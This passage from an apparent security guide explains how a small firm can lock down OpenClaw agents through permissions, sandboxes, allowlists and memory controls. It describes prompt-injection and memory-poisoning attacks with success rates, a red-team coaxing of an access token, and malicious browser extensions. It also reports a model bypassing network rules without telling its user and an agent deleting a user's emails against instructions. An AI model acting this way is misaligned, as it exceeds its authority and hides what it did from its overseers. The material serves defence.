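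Many of these exposed instances would have asked for a password, so a visitor could not necessarily get in. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable and linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. The industry figures are also weak evidence of who was running the software. Bitsight assigns about 95% of its later observations to technology companies, but that category includes firms that rent out servers.

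Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, found hundreds of exposed servers in a brief search. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a misconfigured page let outsiders read the agent's whole configuration file, including every password and access key the agent used. They could also read months of private messages and attachments, and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. They could even change or hide what the owner saw in the chat, so an owner who watched only the chat might have noticed nothing. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher's similar findings from 25 January. The researcher also gave the agent orders through its chat page and gained full control of the container (an isolated environment for programs) in which it ran.

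The office manager can avoid all this by leaving the Gateway on the computer's internal address, which was still the default for an ordinary installation in the 25 November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Security* page. Container images accept outside connections by default, so anyone who installs OpenClaw from one has to set up authentication. The same page warns that a few workplace chat channels trust every member of the workspace without pairing.

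### What the agents may use

Once the operator knows who can reach an agent, she decides which tools it gets. A tool profile is a ready-made set of permissions for one kind of agent. OpenClaw's security documentation gives three examples for Gateways with several agents: full access without a sandbox, read-only tools with a read-only workspace, and permission to send messages but no access to files or the command line. None of them fits a mail agent exactly, so the operator starts from the nearest one and adjusts it.

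After a few adjustments, the lists can contradict each other. For example, an agent's profile may permit reading, drafting and sending email while an office-wide list denies sending. The safe rule is that a denial overrides a permission, so an agent can use only the tools that some list permits and no list denies. In this example, the agent can read and draft email but not send it. The denial still holds if somebody gives the agent a larger profile for a new job months later. The drawback is that the office manager cannot exempt one agent by adding a permission. She has to lift the general denial and deny the tool to each of the other agents.

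Denying a tool doesn't help if another tool has the same effect. A mail agent without a send tool may still be able to send mail by running a mail program from the command line or opening webmail in a browser. In November 2026, an agent with OpenClaw's messaging tool could by default write to any conversation on any connected chat service, so an agent that only needs to report to the coordinator could also write to a client on WhatsApp. An operator should therefore identify the result she wants to prevent, such as client reports leaving the firm, and check every tool that could cause it. The command `openclaw policy` lets her inspect and test the resulting permissions.

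The command line, or shell, is the broadest tool, since it can run almost any program on the computer. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* recommends replacing it with narrow commands the operator has approved in advance. A command that only lists today's surveys would give the coordinator what it needs for the briefing, and an attacker who injected an instruction could do little with it.

### An account for each agent

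Tool permissions limit what the Gateway will carry out, while credentials, the passwords and keys an agent signs in with, determine what the mail service or calendar will accept. If the mail agent signs in as the office manager, the mail service gives it all her access and records its actions under her name. If the agent has its own account, she can give it only the access it needs and close the account without locking herself out.

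One of 1Password's customers installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, was alarmed by how much it could access, and moved it to a separate Mac mini. The customer gave it its own email address and password account, as if it were a new employee, who wouldn't usually be given the owner's password. 1Password sells password management software, so it has an interest in recommending this setup, but the advice is sound.

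Where credentials are kept also matters. O'Reilly's intruders could have collected every key at once because they were all in the configuration file. In IT Brew's *New partnership between 1Password and OpenAI provides access tools, privacy*, 1Password's chief technology officer, Nancy Wang, says the software gives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a credential through a file that exists only in the computer's memory, so the agent doesn't keep it permanently. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps credentials outside the environment in which code written by the model runs. An injected instruction then cannot make that code copy the key, but it may still be able to make the code misuse the service during the run, so the account should have few rights.

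Separate accounts keep agents on one Gateway apart only if the agents' command-line and file access is also limited. For example, if the web-research agent can run commands on the office computer, it may be able to read the mail agent's key from the disk.

*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* (November 2026 copy) describes agent identity as one of five parts of OpenAI's own arrangement, along with trusted control-plane services, sandboxing from Codex, automatic review and observability. A control plane is the software that starts agents and applies their permissions, as the Gateway does in OpenClaw. Observability means keeping records good enough for people to see what an agent did. OpenAI uses these controls even though it has better access than any customer to the models its agents run on. A small firm can't copy most of this, but it can set up separate accounts at little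 cost.

OpenAI follows a similar approach in its product for the public. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says each dot has its own computer and works only across the apps its user has connected. The user can add rules about what the dot may do by itself.

### How far to trust the model

Researchers at the identity company Okta tested what happens when the model is the only defence left, as IT Brew reports in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*. They gave an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, full access to a computer, including its stored passwords. They then played an attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account, so the Gateway treated the attacker's messages as the owner's. The model could still refuse risky requests, but with patience the team persuaded it to reveal an access token in the chat.

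This was a single constructed case, so it gives no success rate, and the attack had to be slow. Newer models may resist such an attack for longer. But an allowlist checks only the account, which someone else may have taken over. Jeremy Kirk of Okta concluded that the best protection is to limit what the agent can reach. Without access to the password store, the agent could not have revealed the token.

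For commands, by contrast, OpenClaw's default is to let a trusted single operator's agent run them on the host (the computer that runs the Gateway or a paired device) without an approval prompt, according to the September 2026 copy of the trust model. The project calls this an intentional choice about how the product should feel to use and says it is not a vulnerability by itself. The choice fits the project's idea of a trust boundary, because the operator owns the computer and could type the same commands herself. A prompt before each one would slow the agent down without keeping anybody out.

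*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this kind "insecure by default" because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer. The project's argument is about the person who gives the orders, whereas the paper's is about everything else the model reads. Even if the office manager is completely trustworthy, the strangers who write to the shared inbox may not be. Akamai likewise warns that an injected instruction could make the agent use the shell to steal files or install a program that lets the attacker back in.

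The default is defensible when one person gives an agent only material she chose herself, on a spare computer that holds nothing she would mind losing or seeing published. It is a bad choice when the agent reads incoming mail or the open web, when several people can message it, or when the computer holds other people's data. The surveying firm meets all three conditions. Giving the model an unrestricted shell also fits poorly with the project's own advice to assume that the model may be manipulated.

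For unattended work, denying the shell altogether is simpler than turning on approval prompts, because nobody is at the firm to answer them overnight. The maintainers take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack got past a permission rule, a login or a sandbox, so if an email causes the mail agent to misuse a tool that the office manager gave it, the remedy is to change the agent's permissions.

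### Organisations that keep OpenClaw out

Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees in early March 2026 against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to media reports cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. (The article prints the year as 2025, before the program existed.) A month before the warnings, though, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had run an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended.

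Companies reacted similarly. Mint's *OpenClaw* reports that the research firm Gartner called the risk "unacceptable" and suggested blocking all traffic to the platform. It also reports that a Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their laptops or risk losing their jobs. O'Reilly, who has since become OpenClaw's security adviser, told Infosecurity Magazine that he would "by no means" give such an agent unrestricted access to his business and that no set-up is perfectly secure.

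Most of these judgments date from before version 2.0 and are a poor guide to the present defaults. Unsupervised installation remains a problem, though. A company cannot set permissions on a program that an employee has installed without telling anyone, and banning such programs from office devices addresses that directly. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, was still raising the question of access in November. The surveying firm needs a rule of this kind too, because if a surveyor connects a private copy of OpenClaw to his work email, none of the office manager's settings apply to it.

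### The surveying firm's permissions

The office manager can now write down what each agent gets. Anything the table doesn't permit is denied. The fourth column lists the most important denials so that a later profile change cannot undo them.

| Agent | Who may instruct it | What it may use | Explicitly denied | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Office manager, coordinator | Read the inbox, move messages between folders, save drafts, write notes, message the coordinator | Sending, deleting, browser, shell, archive of sent reports | Its own account, limited to the shared inbox |
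| Web-research agent | Office manager, coordinator | Search and open public pages, write notes, message the coordinator | Submitting forms, signing in, shell, mail, office files | None |
| Coordinator | The five staff, in the office chat | Read the calendar, post in the office chat, give the others work, write notes | Changing the calendar, client files, browser, shell, mail | Read-only calendar account, its own chat account |

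Only the office manager may change settings or give control commands. The other four can ask the coordinator for anything in its row, so the row contains nothing she would hide from any of them.

The coordinator no longer has access to the client files, as it did on the first afternoon. It used them mainly to find the addresses of the day's sites, which she can put in the calendar entries instead. The web-research agent can no longer fill in order forms, so it lists the materials and a person places the order.

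The mail agent's row is hard to enforce because some mail services treat drafting and sending as one permission. With those services, only the Gateway's tool list prevents sending, and a mistake in the list would let the agent send mail. If the office manager's mail service works this way, she can give the agent a read-only account and have it write its drafts in a document for a person to copy. A read-only account can't move messages either, so she would have to sort the inbox with the mail service's own rules. These changes are a small inconvenience for a firm with 40 emails a day.

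With these permissions, the 7:50 email achieves much less. The mail agent may still treat the false office rule as real, but it can't open the archive of sent reports or send anything. It may pass the rule to the coordinator, which has no reports to give away. Some private data could still leak, because the inbox and calendar contain clients' names and addresses, and the web-research agent can send text out in a web address. The firm can't prevent that through the tool list without removing the browser, so it also has to limit which addresses the browser can reach and what the coordinator may pass to the web-research agent.

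## Isolating code and the browser

The office manager has taken the shell, the sending tool and the client files away from her agents, but the web-research agent still uses a browser on the office computer to open pages written by strangers. A flaw in that browser or a mistake in the tool list could expose the computer's files and the other devices in the office. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. It would contain much of the damage, but text on a page could still mislead the model.

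### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the computer they protect. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (June 2026 copy) describes sandboxes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, ranging from a light wrapper around each command to a full virtual machine. It adds that isolation matters most when the agent runs unattended or with few permission prompts. The operator of an always-on agent mostly chooses among three kinds.

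A container gives programs their own view of the files and the network, but they still use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so code that takes over that kernel must still break through the virtualisation software to reach the host. A small virtual machine works the same way but includes only the parts that one job needs. A separate computer shares no hardware with the operator's machine, though the two may share a network and some passwords.

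| | What it shares with the operator's computer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and any folders the operator connects | Little memory and a quick start; some setup |
| Small virtual machine | The physical machine | Memory set aside for it; a second operating system to update |
| Separate computer | Only the network and any accounts used on both | The purchase, the electricity and another machine to maintain |

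The firm's Gateway runs on its own computer, which protects the staff's laptops. But all three agents run there, so the firm also has to keep the web-research agent away from the mail agent's credentials. A container is a reasonable choice for this. The web-research agent has no shell, so an attacker using a hostile page would normally need one flaw to take over the browser and another to get out of the container. If the agent ran programs it had downloaded, a virtual machine would be worth the extra memory.

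### OpenClaw's sandbox and what stays outside it

OpenClaw's sandbox has three modes. It was off by default in July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, so commands and file tools ran directly on the host unless the operator changed the setting.

| Mode | What runs in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| `off` (the default) | Nothing |
| `non-main` | Tools in every session except the agent's main one |
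| `all` | Tools in every session |

Operators may not expect the `non-main` mode to treat group chats and direct messages differently. Each group chat has its own session, so it runs in the sandbox. Direct messages normally go to the main session, so a command that a surveyor requests privately may run on the host, while the same request in the group chat runs in a container. The `all` mode is safer for an agent that reads outsiders' text.

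When the operator turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw uses Docker, a common container program, by default. The container starts with no network access, cannot change its own system files, and uses a separate workspace instead of the agent's real one. Commands inside it do not inherit the host's environment variables, where people often keep access keys. Each agent gets one container for all its sessions, but the operator can choose one per session instead.

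She can also undo much of this protection by connecting a host folder to the container, which lets code inside reach that folder. By default, OpenClaw refuses to connect system folders, folders where credentials are usually stored, or the socket that controls Docker.

OpenClaw calls its sandbox "not a perfect security boundary," and some parts of the system always run outside it. The Gateway stays on the host and holds the connections to the chat services, so an agent in a sandbox can still send messages if it has the messaging tool. The elevated execution setting runs commands outside the sandbox, and the office manager should leave it off.

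Putting the Gateway in a container as well adds less protection than it may appear to. A Gateway in a container needs access to the host's Docker socket to start sandboxes for its agents, and a program with that access can usually take over the host.

The operator should also find out what happens when a sandbox can't start. If OpenClaw's default container image is missing, the run stops with instructions for building it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's default in May 2026 was to show a warning and run the commands without a sandbox, unless the operator had set it to fail instead. An unattended agent should stop, because no one is there to read the warning.

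### How an agent uses a browser

The agent works mainly from a snapshot, a text outline of the page that gives each link, button and field a reference. According to the July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's browser documentation, the agent takes a snapshot, chooses a reference and asks the browser to click, type, drag or select. If the page changes, the old references may stop working, and the agent takes a new snapshot. It can also take a screenshot when the outline leaves something out, such as a chart. If its model can't read images, a second model can describe the screenshot.

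To find the price of slate, the web-research agent might open the supplier's site, take a snapshot, click the button that closes a cookie notice, take another snapshot and read the price list. Both snapshots go into the model's context, including any other text on the page. If the site requires a login or CAPTCHA, the agent should report that it needs a person, according to OpenClaw's instructions.

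OpenClaw puts all these actions into one browser tool, so the office manager can't use the tool list to deny form submission, as her written permissions require, while still allowing other clicks. A click that opens a price list and a click that submits an order are the same kind of action. She could instead give the agent a simpler tool that fetches a page's text without clicking anything, or use a network filter that rejects requests that submit data. She can also turn off the agent's ability to run its own code inside a page, which OpenClaw allowed by default in the September copy of its browser settings.

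### Managed and signed-in profiles

A browser profile stores cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a visitor who has already signed in. Whoever controls the profile can use the signed-in accounts without knowing their passwords. OpenClaw's July documentation lists three built-in profiles.

| Profile | Accounts the agent can use | Must someone be at the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw`, the managed browser (default) | Only those the operator adds | No |
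| `user` | The operator's own, in her everyday Chrome | Yes, to approve the first connection |
| `chrome` | The operator's own, through a browser extension | No |

The `chrome` profile lets someone with only a phone ask the agent to use a site where their home computer is already signed in. This is convenient, but it is the riskiest profile for an always-on agent because the agent can act as its owner with nobody at the screen. If a page tricks the model, the agent may be able to reach the owner's webmail in another tab. The extension can limit the agent to selected tabs, but OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* (September 2026 copy) notes that the recommended setting for new connections to a personal browser is access to all ordinary tabs.

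A managed profile can gradually lose its separation. In October 2026, OpenClaw let Mac users copy chosen cookies from a personal browser into a managed one, and each copied cookie can sign the managed browser in to an account. Connecting another computer can have a similar effect. According to the July documentation, OpenClaw may automatically send browser requests to a connected computer, where it can use every browser profile set up for OpenClaw unless the operator limits them. If the office manager connects her laptop for some other purpose, the web-research agent could end up using her browser, so she should turn off this automatic routing.

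Browser extensions are another reason to keep the agent out of a personal profile. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in several browsers, including Chrome, Edge and Comet. OpenClaw's sandboxed browser starts with extensions disabled.

### Addresses inside the office network

The office computer can reach places that the public internet can't, such as the router's settings page, the printer, the file server and the Gateway's control page. If a hostile web page gets the agent to open one of them, the attacker has a way into the office network. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). On a rented cloud server, the target is often an internal address that returns the server's credentials.

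OpenClaw's browser blocks private and internal addresses by default, according to *Browser control risks*. If the agent needs one internal page, the operator can make an exception for that host. Another setting, whose name begins with "dangerously", allows access to the whole private network. A separate list blocks named sites, but an entry for all of a site's subdomains doesn't cover the main address, which needs its own entry.

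This protection has failed before. According to OSV, versions before 2026.4.14 could allow private addresses by default even where the operator expected them to be blocked. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) describes another fault, in which the browser passed the first check and then reached a private address through a later click.

The check still has gaps because it runs inside the browser's own controls. OpenClaw's *Browser configuration* (September 2026 copy) says that the check can miss some redirects, pop-ups and background requests, and that complete isolation requires a filter outside the browser.

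The managed browser does not follow the Gateway's proxy settings, so an operator who sends the Gateway's traffic through a filtering proxy may wrongly assume that the browser uses it too. If she points the browser at the proxy, OpenClaw blocks this setup unless she also allows access to private addresses. It is simpler to put the filter on the network that the browser uses. OpenClaw's sandboxed browser has a separate Docker network where the operator can do this.

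### What a sandbox can't keep out

If somebody hides a paragraph in the supplier's page that tells any visiting assistant to report a false price, running the browser in a container with no client files and blocking private addresses won't help. The page snapshot still has to leave the container and enter the model's context for the agent to read the page. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces the problem to instructions and page text sharing the same context.

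The consequences are worse if the browser is signed in to an account. If the web-research agent had an account with the roofing supplier, the supplier's server would accept an order from the sandboxed browser just as it would from the office manager's. The firm's sandbox could not stop the order, because it would be processed on the supplier's computers. The web-research agent therefore has no accounts, and the office manager should not add one just to see trade prices.

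### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Published success rates for attacks range from zero to more than 95%, partly because the tests differ in how many attempts attackers get and what defences the agents have. Anthropic's tests of its Claude models show both effects.

| Model and setting | Size of the test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
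| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% by the last attempt | 57.1% by the last attempt |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests. Without safeguards, a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks on the same model failed, so an operator can't assume that a good result in one setting applies in another.

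Anthropic's system card reports that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero with the safeguards in Anthropic's own software. An operator who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw does not automatically get those safeguards, so 3.70% is the better starting point for estimating her risk. Her choice of model also matters a great deal. In the same test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, but only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

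Neither Opus 5 figure should reassure her completely. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The 3.70% rate probably counts individual attempts, because 3.70% of 129 isn't a whole number. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt could be higher.

Repeated attempts also help attackers on a general prompt-injection benchmark that is not limited to browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

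*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of what a persistent attacker can do. The researchers made up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 browser tasks, revising the hostile text after each failure. The original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revision, the attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models.

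Sonnet 5's result may be consistent with the 0.93% in Anthropic's test. If each attempt had an independent 0.93% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time (1 − 0.9907⁶⁴), though the two tests use different attacks.

An attacker who plants text on a supplier's page probably learns less than the *BrowseSafe++* researchers did, because the firm keeps its briefing internal. But if the agent visits that page every working morning, the attacker gets 64 attempts in about three months.

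Success rates also depend on the kind of attack. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, compared with 7.90% for those that had to change something in the application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. An agent that can't place orders is safe from many attacks of the second kind, but an attack could still make it report a false slate price, so a person should check the supplier's page before quoting.

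Detectors and warnings are not dependable defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested several of them in November. Detectors worked well against an older benchmark's obvious pop-ups, cutting the share that agents clicked from 71.8% to between zero and 7.3%. But on the paper's own attack pages, agents still completed the attacker's task in 15.9% to 88.7% of cases, depending on the defence. Warnings in the prompt did not help even on the older benchmark, where agents completed the attacker's task in 35.1% of cases with no defence and in 35.1% to 38.0% with a warning.

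### Network allowlists in NemoClaw and OpenShell

Some hostile text will probably get through, so the operator also needs to limit where the agent can connect. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the OpenClaw program itself inside a sandbox, whereas OpenClaw's own sandbox mode leaves the Gateway outside. NemoClaw's sandbox can reach only listed addresses, and a program called OpenShell enforces the list. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026) explains that a rule can specify the host, port, program making the request, request type and path on the site.

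NVIDIA's *Network Policies* (October 2026 copy) sets out what happens when the agent tries an address that isn't on the list:

1. The agent requests a page from the unlisted host.
2. OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
3. A terminal screen shows the operator the host, the port and the program that made the request.
4. The operator approves or denies it.
5. If she approves, OpenShell adds the host to the running policy.

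If she denies the request, the agent gets a network error, according to NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026). In April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) described the connection as held until she responds. Whether OpenShell holds or blocks the connection, an agent that needs a new site at 7:00 can't reach it until somebody arrives. A long queue also tempts people to approve requests without looking at them.

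Approvals may last longer than the operator expects. In June, NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026) said that approvals survived a restart but disappeared when she destroyed and recreated the sandbox. By October, rebuilding a sandbox kept its current policy, including changes made on the approval screen. A host she approved in a hurry can therefore stay on the list for months, so she should read the whole list after each rebuild. The defaults have changed too. GitHub and Telegram were on the basic list in April, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), but not in October.

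During setup, the operator chooses one of four tiers.

| Tier (October 2026) | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Restricted | A short basic list: NVIDIA's model service, OpenClaw's own sites and a registry of software packages |
| Balanced (default) | The basic list, more software sources and a web search service |
| Open | Also chat services, Outlook, Jira, weather and reference sites |
| Personal | Almost any public or private address on the two standard web ports |

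The Personal tier removes most of the protection. OpenShell does not ask for approval on those two ports, and the agent can send data to any server it can reach on them, including devices on the office network. NVIDIA recommends the tier only for trusted prompts and data, which rules out an agent that reads strangers' web pages.

A network rule enforced in code also helps when nobody is attacking. While monitoring its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. In one case, the model had instructions not to fetch web pages from the command line, but it reasoned that the rule didn't apply, fetched the page and did not tell the user. In another, an earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, and the request failed because the sandbox did not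 have the weakness the model tried to exploit.

An allowlist still can't make a permitted site safe. A listed supplier's page may contain hostile text, and the agent can put private information in a search query or web address that the rules permit. OpenShell's rules also identify the program making the request, so if all three of the firm's agents ran in the same OpenClaw process, the web-research agent could share the mail agent's permission to reach the mail service. The firm would need a separate sandbox for web research to keep the two agents' allowlists separate.

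### Settings for the web-research agent

A strict list will break some of the agent's work. Suppose the firm checks six suppliers and one weather service each morning, and each site loads its pages from four hosts. The list then has 28 entries, and if one supplier moves its price table to a new host, the agent can't get those prices until somebody updates the list. If the agent could reach any host, it would still get the prices, but a hostile page could also make it fetch or send anything.

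For the 7:00 briefing, the strict list is worth the trouble. The sites rarely change, and a missing price costs one person a few minutes. Finding a new supplier is different, since nobody can list the sites in advance. For that, the agent can use the results from a listed search service and give a surveyor the links to open himself. These are the office manager's settings:

| Setting | Choice | What the firm gives up |
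|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Docker, mode `all`, no connected host folders | Easy file sharing with the other agents |
| Browser | Managed profile inside the sandbox; no copied cookies and no access to browsers on other machines | Trade prices that require an account |
| The agent's own code in web pages | Off | Some pages that are awkward to read |
| Private addresses | Blocked, no exceptions | Pages on the office file server |
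| Outside connections | Search service, weather service and regular suppliers, filtered outside the browser | Unlisted sites, until she adds them |

A basic network filter can check which host the browser contacts, but not whether the browser is reading a page or submitting a form. The agent could still send an enquiry through a listed supplier's contact page. It has no account or payment details, so the harm is probably limited to an embarrassing message, unless the coordinator has given it something private. The office manager can accept that risk for a few known suppliers. If she doesn't want to, she should give the agent the page-fetching tool instead of the browser.

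When these settings break a task, the symptoms usually show which part is responsible.

| What has happened | What the office manager sees | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The container image is missing | Runs that need the sandbox stop with instructions for building it | Build the image |
| The browser can't start | Every page fails, and the start command reports that the browser is not reachable | Run OpenClaw's browser check, `openclaw browser doctor` |
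| OpenClaw has blocked a private address | The browser starts and lists its tabs, but one page fails with a policy error | Find out why the agent wanted that address |
| A supplier has moved to an unlisted host | One site fails or loads only in part, while the others work | Check the host in the filter's log before adding it |
| A site wants a login or a CAPTCHA | The agent reports that it needs a person | Look up the price by hand |
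| The sandbox is off after a configuration change | Everything appears to work | Run `openclaw sandbox explain`, which shows the mode in force |
| A hostile page has changed the agent's answer | A normal briefing with a wrong price | Compare the price with the supplier's page |

The last two failures produce no error message. The office manager can find the first by checking the sandbox mode after every update. The second may leave a trace if the page also contained an instruction to contact an unlisted host, because the filter logs any attempt to do so. If the page changed only the price, the log will look normal, and the mistake will last until somebody opens the supplier's site.

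## Governing what the agents remember

A false slate price does more harm if the web-research agent saves it in its notes. The supplier may correct the page the next day, but the notes will still contain the wrong figure, and the agent may quote it for weeks. The office manager therefore has to decide what her agents may save, who may change it, and how to find and remove a false entry.

### How a note gets back to the model

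The agents' memory consists of plain text files that she can open in any editor, according to the 23 November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. A note can pass through four stages:

1. The agent writes it. During its work, the agent adds observations to a daily note, a file named after the date.
2. The Gateway indexes it. It splits the files into short passages and stores them in a database with numbers that represent their meaning, so a search for "roof tiles" can find a passage about slate.
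3. A nightly pass may promote it. This pass, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, picks notes that have proved useful in several searches and merges them into a long-term file, `MEMORY.md`.
4. The framework puts it into the context. The long-term file and a short file of user preferences, `USER.md`, load at the start of a session. The agent normally has to search for anything in the daily notes.

The search ranks passages by relevance, importance and age. In the October 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a note's weight halves every 30 days. A 60-day-old note therefore counts a quarter as much as a new one, but the agent can still find it.

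In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the disk of a computer running a February version of OpenClaw. They found the agent's notes, search database, full session transcripts and credentials in one hidden folder. Any backup of that folder should be protected like a password file.

The nightly pass was off by default in OpenClaw's May documentation and on by default in the September copy. If an operator updated over the summer, the pass may now be rewriting the agent's long-term memory even though the operator never chose to turn it on.

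### Notes, instructions and conversation

The office manager needs different rules for three kinds of text.

| | Example at the firm | Where it is | Who should change it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes about the world | A client prefers phone calls | Daily notes, `MEMORY.md` | The agent, with review | A wrong note returns as fact |
| Instructions | Never promise a survey date | `AGENTS.md` | The office manager only | Hostile text gets in, and the agent obeys it |
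| The running conversation | "Leave the roofing emails alone today" | The current session | Anyone taking part | Compaction drops part of it |

All three share one context, so the agent can treat a sentence in the notes as an instruction if it is worded like one. This is more likely with `USER.md`, which contains preferences written as commands ("Always", "Never", "Prefer") and which the nightly pass could write to in the October copy. The office manager should read that file as carefully as the instructions.

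### A wrong note that returns as fact

An agent can save false notes even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a client writes that Friday might suit her better, and the mail agent notes that the survey has moved to Friday. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audits this kind of mistake in Hermes Agent and a second personal agent, OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed 86% to 100% of the time. After the user revised a value, Hermes still kept the old one in 27% to 47% of cases.

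*MemDoctor* (2026) traces how such errors affect an agent's answers. The researchers altered records in an agent's memory and found that distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits. Of the wrong answers, 97% cited the altered record. When the researchers asked the model to find the fault without telling it that the answer was wrong, it found nothing in two thirds of these cases. The test covers only 20 scenes and one model, but the office manager still has good reason not to rely on the mail agent to check its own notes. A cited note doesn't confirm an answer either, unless somebody checks the email behind it.

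Wrong notes can also multiply. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can follow a faulty rule from its notes, then summarise the resulting work in a new note that repeats the rule. Deleting the first note then leaves the second in place. OpenClaw partly guards against this by marking text recalled from memory, so that the agent doesn't save it again as a new fact.

### Hostile text that the agent saves and later obeys

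In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an email, web page or document so that an agent will save it to memory. The attacker needs only one successful write and can then delete the source, whereas an ordinary prompt injection must be in the context each time it works.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how often this works against OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with their default memory settings. The 3,240 test cases covered email, web browsing, calendars and four other kinds of work. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task using material that contained planted text. The researchers then checked whether the agent's memory contained the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it did, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the saved text affected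 what the agent said or did.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the planted text | 34.25% of cases | 66.67% of cases |
| The saved text affected a later session | 17.40% of saved cases | 64.70% of saved cases |

The overall success rate was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results. The version of OpenClaw in the test retrieved a memory only when the agent decided to search. Hermes saves more readily and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. Both behaviors help an agent remember an attacker's text as well as useful information.

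The researchers also tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. For a firm that gets 40 emails a day, that means about two false alarms in a five-day week. Another detector, CommandSans, flagged 45% of harmless texts, or 18 emails a day at the same firm. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks that contained an explicit command or trigger, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve its overall detection rate. A plausible false statement contains nothing suspicious, so a detector can at best supplement other defences.

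The percentages won't carry over exactly to the firm's agents. The experiment used one model, and it supplied emails and web pages as labelled blocks that the agent was told to distrust. It also tested a version of OpenClaw that predates the current source-tracking and deletion controls, which the project approved on 25 August, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026).

Newer commercial assistants have the weakness too. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers got ChatGPT-5.4 with extended thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save a planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts each. In tests of agents taking actions, planted memories came up in 94% to 98% of later tasks on a closely related subject, but only 13% to 18% of those on a distant one. An operator who checks for poisoning with an unrelated question will therefore probably see nothing wrong.

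### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost part of her inbox though no attacker was involved. Her OpenClaw agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026, she also gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

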